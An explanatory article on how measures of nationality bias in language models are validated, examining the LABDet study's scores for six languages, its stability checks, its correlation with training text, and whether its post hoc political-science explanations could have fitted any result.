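# Using political scientists' judgement to validate measures of group bias in language models

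## What is group bias in a language model, and what would validate a measure of it?

Group bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model treats or describes social groups when only the group named changes. A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A model would show group bias if, for example, it wrote several hundred short stories about a Syrian neighbour and several hundred about a Danish one, with otherwise identical instructions, and made the Syrian a threat far more often. Researchers have devised many procedures, called bias measures, that turn such differences into a score for each group.

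A bias score can be precise without measuring bias, so it needs to be checked. For nationalities and religions, one possible check is to compare the scores with what political scientists know. They have long studied stigma against minorities, conflicts between states and old alliances, and a bias score should perhaps fit their findings. LABDet, a 2023 study of nationality bias in six languages, is the clearest example of a measure defended this way. The strength of such a defence depends on how the scores are produced and on what other evidence could support them.

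### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word. (Some older models, such as Google's BERT, instead predict a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.) When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Developers then turn it into a chat model through post-training, in which they train it further on selected material and reward the outputs that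 human raters prefer. A base model therefore mostly reflects what people wrote, while a chat model also reflects what its developer rewarded, so the same bias measure can give different results on the two.

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers called an embedding, which is one kind of internal representation. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, so "doctor" ends up closer to "nurse" than to "gravel". Researchers usually measure this closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Early embeddings gave each word one fixed list, but in current models the list changes with the sentence, so "Syrian" has different embeddings in a recipe and in a war report. If "Syrian" appears near "war" and "refugee" in much of the training text, its embedding will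 reflect that association, even though nobody entered an opinion about Syrians.

### Four ways of scoring group bias

The oldest family works on word associations. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Their version for embeddings needs four word lists, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes: two lists of targets (Syrian first names and Danish first names, say) and two of attributes, with pleasant words such as "health" and "love" set against unpleasant ones such as "war" and "death". For each name *w* the researcher computes

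*s(w)* = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

and then compares the average of *s* across the two lists of names. With embeddings learned from ordinary web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had already found in people.

Companies often keep the embeddings of their chat models private, so researchers have adapted the test to use prompts instead. In one such prompt, which *Could you be wrong* (2025) reproduces, the model is told to write "Sara" or "John" after every word in a list that can include "professional" and "kitchen". *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models that look unbiased on direct questions still make stereotyped pairings on this kind of test. The prompted score is related to the embedding score but tracks the model's decisions more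 closely.

Another family of measures uses the probabilities a model assigns to words in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) uses simple templates such as "T are A", where T is a group and A is an attribute. A researcher might compare the probabilities of "Syrian" and "Danish" in "___ people are dangerous". Because some words are more common than others, the researcher divides each word's probability by its probability when the attribute is also hidden, then takes the logarithm.

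Sentiment measures use a second program to grade a model's open-ended writing from negative to positive. For example, Venkit and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced more negative text about nationalities with fewer internet users (cited in Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*).

A forced-choice question gives the model only two possible answers. In one scenario from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model must say which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swap the two countries and average the results, so that a habit of picking whichever comes first cancels out. They also ask which country acted *less* justifiably, and a model with a real preference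 should then name the other country.

The choice among these families can change whether a model appears biased. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that models that looked almost unbiased when tested on one group at a time showed severe stereotyped preferences when they had to compare groups. A model could therefore score as neutral toward Syrians on one measure and hostile on another.

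### Why a score needs validating

Bias in a language model can't be measured directly, as a person's height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a quantity of this kind a "construct". Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, put bias in this class with intelligence, because a bias score is an imperfect stand-in for bias, just as an IQ test is for intelligence. They add that the field has no "gold standard" measure to compare new ones with. When two bias measures disagree, there is therefore no trusted third measure to settle which is right. A score twice as high also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is twice as biased.

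A measure of bias also needs a zero point, the result an unbiased model would get. One published test uses the sentence "People who came from ___ are pirates" and counts a model as biased if it favours some countries over others. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) points out that Austria has no coast and Somalia does. It is unclear whether an unbiased model should ignore that difference. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) makes the choice explicit by defining bias as the distance between the associations a researcher observes and a set of reference associations that the researcher must state. Suppose a model links "dangerous" to Syrians three times as strongly as to Danes. Rescaled to add up to 1, the associations are 0.75 and 0.25. Against an equal reference of 0.5 and 0.5, the bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.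 Against a reference of 0.6 and 0.4, the same model's bias is only 0.3. Whether the reference should be equality or reality is disputed, and calculation can't settle it.

So the evidence for a bias measure has to be indirect, and much of it takes the form of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of values move together. The common version for rankings is Spearman's:

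ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of groups and *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks. If a bias score and an opinion poll rank five nationalities identically, ρ is 1; if they differ only in swapping two neighbours, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. That sounds impressive, but five groups have only 120 possible orders and five of them would give 0.9 or better, so pure luck gets there about one time in 24.

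Reliability requires only that repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. If the score for Syrians changes sign when "Syrians" becomes "people from Syria", there is little point in asking what it measures. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the word-association test sometimes gives contradictory results for word lists of similar meaning. They also cite two studies in which gender-bias scores for BERT varied with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. This variation is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the measure is unreliable or that the retrained models learned different biases.

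A reliable measure can still fail to capture the concept it is named after. A test made of thirty copies of one question would be perfectly consistent, whatever that question measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its intended concept. *BiAxisBias* (2026) states that it concerns how a score is interpreted, not merely whether the score repeats.

### The kinds of validity, applied to a score for Syrians

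A measure of group bias has face validity if its results look plausible. If a score that supposedly captures attitudes toward nationalities ranked Syrians as the best-liked of fifty in text from a model trained on European tabloids, most readers would suspect a bug. This check is easy to run, but a surprising result is also easy to explain away. When Bommasani and Liang tried it on occupations, their measures mostly matched American stereotypes (carpenters male, nurses female), but librarians came out as male in Wikipedia text. Their explanation, that Wikipedia covers high-ranking librarians, who have historically been mostly men, is sensible, but they found it after seeing the result.

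A measure has content validity if it covers the relevant parts of the concept and leaves out the rest. Attitudes toward Syrians include warmth, fear, pity and willingness to live next door, and a single scale from negative to positive does not distinguish between these. A sentence about Syrians may also be negative because it describes a bombing, which does not indicate dislike. Sometimes the formula itself is wrong. Bommasani and Liang found an earlier gender-bias measure that *adds* a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman", when it should subtract one from the other.

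A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same thing. For example, models with a low word-association score for Syrians should also tend to side against Syrians in forced choices. In the largest recent check of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard test sets). Model rankings on different bias benchmarks often correlated weakly, with many correlations near or below zero. Scores for race and gender from the *same* benchmark agreed better than scores for gender from two different benchmarks, so the design of the test seems to have affected scores more than the choice of group did. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have many dimensions, in which case weak correlations need not mean the tests are bad. But a single number labelled "bias" would then be hard to defend.

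Discriminant validity requires the reverse, that the score *not* follow things it isn't meant to measure. For Syrians, the obvious ones are how often the word "Syrian" occurs in the training text and how capable the model is in general. Desai and colleagues found the second problem in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. Accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly.

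A measure has predictive validity if its scores forecast something related that matters. For example, a low score for Syrians would predict that a model ranks flat-hunters with Syrian names lower when a landlord uses it to sort applications. Bommasani and Liang ran a test of this type with American employment figures. They took word embeddings from each decade of the twentieth century, scored 104 occupations for gender bias, and compared the averages with the labour statistics of the same decades. Their own measure correlated with the statistics at 0.83. The measure that adds where it should subtract correlated at −0.65 for gender and −0.90 for race, so its scores tended to move in the opposite direction to the statistics.

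### How often researchers check

Published bias tests often leave out information needed to judge whether they are valid. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers, all of which probe models with prompts or sentence templates. In 11% of the tests it was unclear which bias was being tested, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model should behave. For 71% the papers gave no reason for the words chosen to represent the groups, and for 20% they did not list the words. This is a serious gap for any score about Syrians, because "Syrians", "Syrian refugees" and a list of Arabic first names are three different probes. About a quarter of the tests relied on sentiment, usually without examining whether low sentiment amounts to harm, and 42% covered a single model. Only one reviewer read most of the papers, and some of the categories require judgement, but the reviewers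 say they erred on the side of leniency.

A later, broader review suggests that the problem is not limited to measures of bias. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of every kind. About 53% of the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as a remark that the design captures what users want, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

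Bommasani and Liang observe that the field has no standard for the evidence a bias measure needs, and they propose one. Of the validity types above, they require face, content, convergent and predictive validity. A measure should also be useful for testing scientific hypotheses, and its use should have good social consequences. For reliability, they ask for agreement between human annotators and stability under small changes of settings. The list is sensible but hard to satisfy, as their own trial shows. They judged no earlier measure credible enough to serve as a benchmark for convergence, so they compared their automated measure with human judgements of the same text for eight occupations. Against employment figures for 2010, their measure scored 0.42 for gender, lower than three of the older measures in the same comparison.

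### Where experts come in

Several of these checks need evidence from outside the model, called the criterion. External validation means comparing a measure with a criterion that played no part in building it. The criterion can come from opinion polls, labour statistics or results from psychological tests. Van der Wal and colleagues include the social-scientific literature on existing stereotypes as a possible source, and they want social scientists to help design the measures. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the same advice in their checklist for future bias tests.

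Political scientists who study a region or a conflict can help validate a measure of group bias in two ways. The first is to supply a criterion. A panel rates how favourably, say, the Turkish public regards each of twenty nationalities, without having seen any model's scores, and the researcher then computes the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Because the ratings are fixed beforehand, the scores can fail to match them. A mismatch would still need interpreting, because expert ratings may be wrong too, and nobody knows in advance how closely a model should mirror a society. The second is to judge whether finished scores are plausible, which is a better-informed check of face validity. A specialist will notice an absurd ranking that a computer scientist would miss, but also knows enough history to find a reason for almost any ranking. The LABDet paper starts from finished scores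 and uses published political science in place of a panel.

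## How was political science used to check a measure of nationality bias?

LABDet is a procedure for scoring how positively a language model represents different nationalities. In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) applied it to one model in each of six languages: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German and Turkish. Every model favoured some nationalities over others. The researchers then used political science to check qualitatively whether the rankings made sense. For instance, Armenians came last in the Turkish model, which fits the long hostility between Turkey and Armenia. The researchers also compared the English model's scores with its training text by calculating a correlation.

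### How LABDet arrives at a score

LABDet trains a sentiment classifier, a small program that sorts a finished language model's embeddings into positive and negative. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during this training.

To train the classifier, the researchers wrote about ten sentence templates per language and filled them in from lists of roughly 20 nouns and 25 adjectives. One English template yields "This experience is making me feel happy" and "This day is making me feel angry". The adjective decides the label, so the first is positive and the second negative. The templates produced about 3,500 labelled sentences per language, none of which names a nationality. The language model turns each sentence into a series of embeddings, LABDet averages them, and the classifier learns to tell the positive averages from the negative ones. The classifier is a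 support vector machine, a fairly simple method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two sets of points.

The LABDet classifier is trained on text that mentions no nationalities, so if it scores "Syrian" below "Dutch" in the same sentence, the difference must come from how the language model represents the two words. Existing collections of labelled text contain biases of their own. A classifier trained on them might give a sentence about Iranians a low score because most of its training examples about Iranians were angry.

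That doesn't show that the difference reflects dislike, since the embedding of "Syrian" may be influenced by war reporting. The classifier was also trained on sentences about how a day or an experience makes someone feel, whereas LABDet applies it to sentences about people.

For the measurement itself, the researchers wrote new sentences with deliberately flat adjectives, such as "This Syrian person is average". They swapped in one nationality after another. They also ran each sentence with a blank token, the symbol that takes the place of a hidden word when a model like BERT is in training. The score for a nationality *g* is its relative sentiment:

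*R(g)* = average over all sentences *t* of [*S*(*t* with *g*) − *S*(*t* with the blank token)]

where *S* is the positivity that the classifier assigns to a sentence.

The researchers' own example uses Turks and Greeks. In the Turkish model, "Turk" has a relative sentiment of +0.16 and "Greek" has −0.17. In the Dutch model the order flips, with −0.40 for Turks and +0.40 for Greeks. Suppose, to pick a number, that the Turkish classifier gave the blank sentence 0.50. It would then give 0.66 to the sentence with "Turk" and 0.33 to the one with "Greek". (The researchers word the subtraction the other way round, but their signs only fit this order.)

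Scores are measured against a blank sentence, so a negative score means "less positive than a person of unstated nationality". In Turkish text, that person is probably a Turk. A different reference would have moved all of a model's scores up or down together, without changing the ranking of nationalities or the gaps between them, such as the 0.33 between Turks and Greeks in the Turkish model. The sizes of scores are hard to compare between languages, since each language has its own model, classifier and sentences. The −0.40 for Turks in Dutch isn't necessarily a stronger bias than the −0.17 for Greeks in Turkish.

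### Six small models, about fifteen groups each

The researchers tested BERT for English and related models for the other languages: ArabicBERT, BERTje (Dutch), CamemBERT (French), BERTurk (Turkish) and a German BERT. These are small, older models, mostly from 2019 and 2020. They can't hold a conversation, so the study has no direct bearing on chat models. Their one advantage here is that no developer had post-trained them to be polite about nationalities.

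Each model works in a single language, so the researchers could pair it with a society. The match is close for Turkish but much looser for English or French, because people on several continents wrote the text. Arabic has no single home country, so the researchers used "Arab" as the home group.

The researchers chose around 15 nationalities and ethnicities per language. Each list has the home nationality, large minorities in the country, and nationalities with which the country has an alliance or a conflict. They later interpreted the results using much the same categories.

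To decide which scores differ from zero, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each nationality, the test ranks the differences between each sentence and its blank version by size, then compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. If the nationality made no difference, the two totals should be about equal. The researchers called a nationality negative or positive only if chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in 10,000 times. This threshold is so strict that a two-sided test needs at least 15 sentences to reach it, even if every difference has the same sign (2/2¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006). With about 90 combinations of model and nationality, chance alone should produce almost no false positives.

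However, the test is limited because it treats sentences from the same template as independent evidence when they aren't independent. A difference can also be very consistent but very small.

### How stable the scores are

Köksal and colleagues varied the set-up and correlated the new scores with the old, because a ranking that changed with the wording would not be worth interpreting. They used Pearson's correlation, *r*, which compares the scores themselves, whereas Spearman's compares their ranks.

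| What the researchers changed | Where they tested it | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: support vector machine or small neural network | Six languages | 0.94 |
| Flat templates or templates with emotional words | English only, six models | 0.83 |
| Templates or real sentences from the web | Six languages, with Arabic as an exception | 0.89 |
| Real sentences from the web or from Wikipedia | Six languages | 0.98 |

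The emotional templates include "This [nationality] person made me feel [state]", with states such as "furious" and "glad". For the real sentences, the researchers searched web text and Wikipedia for sentences that mention a nationality, then replaced that nationality with each of the others. These results are good for a bias measure, since earlier measures often changed with slight rewording. However, an *r* of 0.83 leaves about 30% of the variation unshared, so adjacent entries in a ranking of 15 could swap places.

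In Arabic, the scores from templates and from real sentences differed significantly. According to an earlier draft of the paper, this is because Arabic words have to agree in definiteness, number, gender and case, and swapping one nationality for another breaks the agreement. That explanation is plausible, but readers still can't tell which Arabic scores to trust, so conclusions from the Arabic model deserve less weight than the rest.

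The correlations also don't test whether the scores have the right sign, because Pearson's *r* stays the same if every score shifts by an equal amount. If using real sentences lowered every nationality's score by 0.2, the scores could still correlate perfectly with those from the templates while several groups moved from "positive" to "negative". The checks therefore support statements such as "Armenians rank below Koreans in Turkish" better than "the Turkish model is biased against Armenians".

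Most languages also had only one model, and a retrained model might rank the groups differently. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of stereotyped sentences to compare ten versions of one English model that differed only in the random seed. The overall bias score varied by 3.94 percentage points across the ten, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. If nationality scores behave similarly, the general shape of LABDet's rankings is more reliable than the position of any one group, which is a problem for the political interpretation because it relies heavily on individual groups.

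### Minorities, conflicts and old alliances

Syrians, Israelis and Afghans rank low in most of the six models, and Americans and Indians rank high. The rankings otherwise differ by language, and the researchers see three patterns in the differences. The table gives only the main cases they discuss.

| Model | Groups with low scores | Groups with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Israeli | American |
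| Dutch | Syrian, Moroccan, Indonesian, Ukrainian, German | American |
| English | Syrian, Arab, Chinese, Mexican, Iranian, German | Indian, Nigerian |
| French | Syrian, Ukrainian, German | Moroccan, Senegalese, American |
| German | Syrian, Ukrainian, Moroccan, Nigerian | Turk |
| Turkish | Armenian (lowest), Israeli, Syrian | Korean (highest) |

The first pattern concerns immigrants and minorities. Political scientists have documented stigma against Syrians in Turkey and Europe, and the Turkish, Dutch, German and French models all give Syrians low scores. The evidence here is fairly direct. Among the works the researchers cite are a 2018 survey experiment on refugees and xenophobia in Turkey, by Getmansky, Sınmazdemir and Zeitzoff, and Poushter's 2016 overview of European opinion on the refugee crisis. The researchers put Moroccans and Indonesians in the Netherlands in the same class,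 along with Ukrainians in Europe. (The models predate the recent wave of Ukrainian refugees.)

Other minorities have high scores, however, such as Moroccans and Senegalese in French, and Indians and Nigerians in English. The researchers acknowledge that these groups face discrimination, but suggest that their scores are high because large minorities who write in a language add favourable text about themselves to the training data. It may also help that English is an official language in India and Nigeria, and French in Senegal.

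The researchers' main example is the German model. It gives its lowest scores to Syrians, who are recent arrivals, and to the smaller Ukrainian, Moroccan and Nigerian minorities. Turks, the largest immigrant group in Germany and one of the oldest, rank among the highest. Yet the researchers cite a field experiment by Thijssen, Lancee and colleagues (2021) on discrimination against Turkish minorities in the German and Dutch labour markets. The high score for Turks in Germany therefore conflicts with the evidence on discrimination, and the authorship explanation has to account for both. It might be right, but the researchers don't measure how much German text Turkish immigrants wrote. Because the researchers can explain low scores by stigma and high ones by authorship, it is also hard to think of a result for a minority that would have counted against their account.

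The second pattern is geopolitical conflict. The researchers link the low scores of Iranians and Chinese in English to their countries' tensions with the United States, and those of Israelis in Arabic and Turkish to tensions in the Middle East. They cite research on how such tensions lead to prejudice, including Lee's 2022 article on the perceived threat from China and bias against Asian Americans. They also think a group can score low without direct conflict. Syrians, Israelis and Afghans could score low in distant countries simply because most of the news about them is about violence, even if the people who wrote the text weren't prejudiced.

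The third is shared history. Americans rank high in Dutch, French and Arabic, which the researchers attribute to historical alliances. Germans have negative scores in Dutch, English and French, which they attribute to the world wars. For Ukrainians, in addition to migration, they cite Ukraine's past as part of the Soviet Union, the West's rival in the Cold War.

The two most striking cases come from the Turkish model. Armenians rank last, which the researchers attribute to a conflict that goes back to the First World War. Koreans rank first, which initially puzzled them because Korea is far away and has little to do with Turkish politics. They attribute this ranking to the Korean War, in which Turkey gave military support. The war led to a friendship between the two countries that features in Turkish books and films.

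The quality of the evidence varies greatly between cases. For Syrians in Turkey, it includes a survey experiment. For Koreans in Turkey, it consists of a history of the Turkish brigade in the Korean War and an article about *Ayla*, a film set in that war, neither of which measures what Turks think of Koreans now. For the low scores Germans receive in three languages, the researchers cite a study of anti-German feeling in the English town of Hull between 1914 and 1919, which is weak evidence about a Dutch language model trained a century later. Of these three cases, only the Syrian one compares a score with measured attitudes rather than with a plausible story.

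### What the political scientists contributed

Six people wrote the LABDet paper. Köksal, Korhonen and Schütze worked at centres for language technology in Munich and Cambridge. The other three have backgrounds in the social sciences. Omer Yalcin has a doctorate in political science and social data analytics and studies networks of political elites (UMass Amherst profile). M. Tahir Kılavuz is an associate professor of political science who works mainly on the Middle East and North Africa and now leads a project on democracy and anti-immigrant attitudes (Sabancı University profile). Ahmet Akbiyik is a doctoral student in political economy and government who has researched refugee integration (Harvard IQSS profile).

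The team had two trained political scientists and a doctoral student in a related field. Their listed interests suit the questions about refugees and the Middle East well, but none of their profiles mentions work on the Netherlands, France or Korea.

The researchers described the political scientists' contribution differently in two versions of the paper. In the earlier draft, they wrote of "collaborating with political scientists" and credited "our team of political science experts" with choosing the nationalities. In the abstract of the version that appeared in December 2023 as *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, they no longer mention collaborators and describe the comparison as "consulting the political science literature". Both descriptions can be true, because the political scientists were co-authors who would have known which literature to consult.

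The published wording is the safer guide to the evidence, though. The researchers describe no panel of outside experts, and nobody rated how favourably the Turkish or Dutch public regards each nationality. They therefore could not calculate a correlation between LABDet's scores and expert judgement, or measure how far experts agreed with one another. The political check consists of several pages of informed interpretation, which the researchers wrote knowing the scores.

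### The check against training text

The comparison with training text is more formal. Köksal and colleagues could run it only for English, using the two sources of BERT's training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They extended the list to 30 nationalities and ethnicities, extracted every sentence that mentions one (around 6 million), and replaced the mention with a blank token. RoBERTa, a later model related to BERT that they had adapted for sentiment analysis, then rated how positive the rest of each sentence was. A group's context positivity is the average of these ratings.

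Syrians had a context positivity of 55.5, based on 43,000 sentences. Vietnamese had 57.0, Afghans 60.1 and Indians 70.1. Americans scored highest, at 72.2, based on about 1.55 million sentences. The researchers suspect that authorship affects these scores too. Wikipedia supplied over 90% of the sentences that mention a nationality, and the United States has about 21,000 active editors on English Wikipedia, compared with 6,000 in the United Kingdom and 4,000 in India.

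The researchers trace the low score for Vietnamese to articles about the Vietnam War, and the fairly low scores for Japanese (61.1) and Germans (63.0) to the Second World War. A nationality's low score may reflect what happened to its people, or what its army once did, rather than how people regard them today.

Across the 30 groups, context positivity and LABDet's relative sentiment correlated at *r* = 0.59. With only 30 groups this figure is rough. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, gives its margin of error:

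*z* = ½ ln((1 + 0.59)/(1 − 0.59)) ≈ 0.678, with a standard error of 1/√(30 − 3) ≈ 0.192

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives values of *z* from about 0.30 to 1.05, which convert back to a 95% interval for *r* of roughly 0.29 to 0.78. The true relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong, though it is unlikely to be zero. The estimated shared variation is 35%, with an interval from about 8% to 61%. These intervals are slightly too narrow, because the calculation assumes 30 separate cases and the list includes both "Nigerian" and "African", and both "Indian" and "Asian".

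The researchers present the correlation as evidence that the training text caused the model's bias. That is a reasonable reading, since BERT had nothing else to learn from, but the two scores might agree partly because BERT and RoBERTa are alike. Blanking out "Syrian" still leaves words like "Damascus" and "Aleppo" in the sentences. If RoBERTa has learned negative associations with those places, it could rate the sentences too low in the same way that BERT does.

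Later work avoids this by counting words instead of rating sentiment. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) describe LABDet as among the first studies to link training data directly to model bias, but limited by the data available. They used OLMo 7B, a model whose entire training text is public, to study gender in 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job. They then had OLMo and two post-trained versions write more than 3 million texts about people in those jobs. The base model's texts correlated strongly with the training text but were more lopsided, averaging 0.35 on a measure of distance from an even split between men and women, compared with 0.25 for the training text. The correlation was weaker in the post-trained versions.

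Yahia and colleagues show the order of events, which a single correlation can't, by testing two models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, at many points during training. For each stereotype, they calculated whether the stereotyped pair of words (say, "Italy" and "lazy") occurs together in the training text more often than chance, and compared that with the opposite pair ("Italy" and "diligent"). Before training, this comparison did not correlate positively with the models' preferences. From step 2,000 onward, out of well over 100,000 steps, the correlation was consistently significant on both benchmarks, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

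In a comparison of 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, changing the mixture affected the bias, but not predictably. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but it raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other. One mixture of two text collections produced a higher bias score than either collection did alone.

Neither of these later studies used LABDet's score, so they don't narrow the interval around 0.59. But they make it much more credible that a base model picks up associations from its training text and that a measure can detect them, which is LABDet's basic assumption. The political interpretation also assumes that the text reflects what people in Turkey or Germany think. The high score for Turks in the German model suggests that this second assumption can be wrong.

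## Could the historical explanations have fitted any result?

Most of the historical explanations could probably have fitted any result. For nearly every kind of relationship between two peoples, Köksal and colleagues had one explanation that would suit a low score and another that would suit a high one. The agreement between LABDet's rankings and history is therefore weak evidence that the measure works. A few results are better evidence, such as Armenians ranking last in the Turkish model, because hardly anyone would have predicted the opposite.

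The explanations are post hoc, meaning that the researchers composed them after they knew the scores. A post hoc explanation can still be true, but it may add little to the case for the measure. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds that the measure works, afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(the explanations fit, if it works) / *P*(the explanations fit, if it doesn't)

If a team could explain any ranking, even a random one, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay where they were. Predictions made in advance are different. Suppose a team predicts the sign of the score for 15 nationalities, and that a working measure would match 80% of the predictions while a meaningless one would match 50%. If 12 of the 15 come out as predicted, the odds rise by a factor of (0.8/0.5)¹² × (0.2/0.5)³ ≈ 18. (The 80% is invented, and the calculation treats the nationalities as independent, which they aren't.)

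### An explanation for either sign

| Relationship | If the score is negative | If the score is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Minority in the country | People stigmatise the group (Syrians in Turkish, Moroccans in Dutch) | The group writes some of the text (Turks in German, Senegalese in French) |
| Present-day geopolitics | The countries are in conflict (Iranians in English), or the news about a distant country is violent (Afghans) | The countries are allies (the researchers discuss alliances only as history) |
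| Shared history | The countries were enemies (Germans in Dutch, Armenians in Turkish) | The countries were allies (Americans in Dutch, Koreans in Turkish) |

Many groups also fit more than one row. If Americans had ranked low in the Arabic model instead of high, the 2003 invasion of Iraq would have explained it at least as well as old alliances explain the actual result. Decades of trade and shared NATO membership could have explained a high score for Germans in Dutch.

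The clearest example is the Turks, for whom the researchers use the same kind of fact to explain opposite results. They attribute the high score in German to the large Turkish minority in Germany, yet they mention the Turkish minority in the Netherlands as context for the low score in Dutch.

Köksal and colleagues suggest a rule for deciding which explanation applies. Newer and smaller minorities should score low, and older and larger ones high, because older and larger groups write more. This rule can be tested, and it seems to fail in Dutch. Turks and Moroccans began arriving in the Netherlands as guest workers in the 1960s, much as Turks did in Germany, and many people came from Indonesia even earlier. All three groups are among the country's largest minorities, but they score low. Mexicans, the largest immigrant group in the United States, score below zero in English.

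Moroccans score low in Dutch but high in French. The researchers can fairly reply that many people in Morocco use French and very few use Dutch, so Moroccans may well have written more of the French text. This doesn't explain the scores for Turks, because neither German nor Dutch has a comparable position in Turkey.

The other explanations also work less well as predictions. If violent news lowers a group's score even in distant countries, Afghans and Israelis should be near the bottom in English. Their published scores are +0.06 and +0.04, which rank 12th and 13th of 30. If groups score higher when they write more of the text, Americans should be at the top, since they supply by far the most editors of English Wikipedia. They rank 11th, at +0.08. Brazilians have the highest score, +0.40, although Brazil has only 880 active editors on English Wikipedia.

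### Every group came with a story

The researchers chose minorities, allies and adversaries, which is sensible if the aim is to find bias where it matters, but it means that most of the groups already had a history that could explain a biased score. The lists would have made a better test if they had included more groups with no particular connection to the country. For example, political scientists have no reason to expect strong feelings about Paraguayans in Turkish text, so a score of −0.40 for them would have counted against LABDet.

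Some results did surprise the researchers, such as the top score for Koreans in Turkish. They also call the low positivity of English sentences about Germans and Japanese puzzling at first. Each time, they looked further into history and found a war that could account for the result, and they never counted a surprising score against the measure.

The lowest English score, −0.48 for Turks, gets no explanation, though it is well below the −0.38 for Arabs. A historical explanation would be easy to write, perhaps starting with the Ottoman wars in Europe. If the score had been +0.48, one could point out that Turkey is in NATO and that its soldiers fought beside Americans in the Korean War, which supposedly explains the Koreans' score in Turkish.

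The score for Turks may mostly reflect the researchers' choice of word rather than history. They found only 7,000 sentences about Turks in BERT's training text, compared with 282,000 about Greeks and 41,000 about Armenians. English Wikipedia surely mentions Turkish people more often than that, so the researchers probably searched for the noun "Turk" and missed the much more common "Turkish". If they used the same word in their test sentences, BERT was given "This Turk person is average", which is odd English, and "Turk" often appears in accounts of old wars. A good historical explanation for the score would have made people less likely to check the wording.

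### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiment comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell one group the outcome, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the four had happened.

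| Outcome | Average probability from students who didn't know | Average probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of these groups had only 20 students, but Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events. The probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

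The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a second set of groups, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The reported outcome changed which facts seemed to matter. Similarly, the Korean War may look like an important influence on Turkish attitudes mainly to someone who has just seen Koreans at the top of a ranking.

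Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, but this barely helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points.

Political experts have shown a similar effect. The Independent's *I thought Sunak would be PM. Here's what I got wrong* (2022) quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers, and on average they remembered giving a probability 31 percentage points higher than they actually had.

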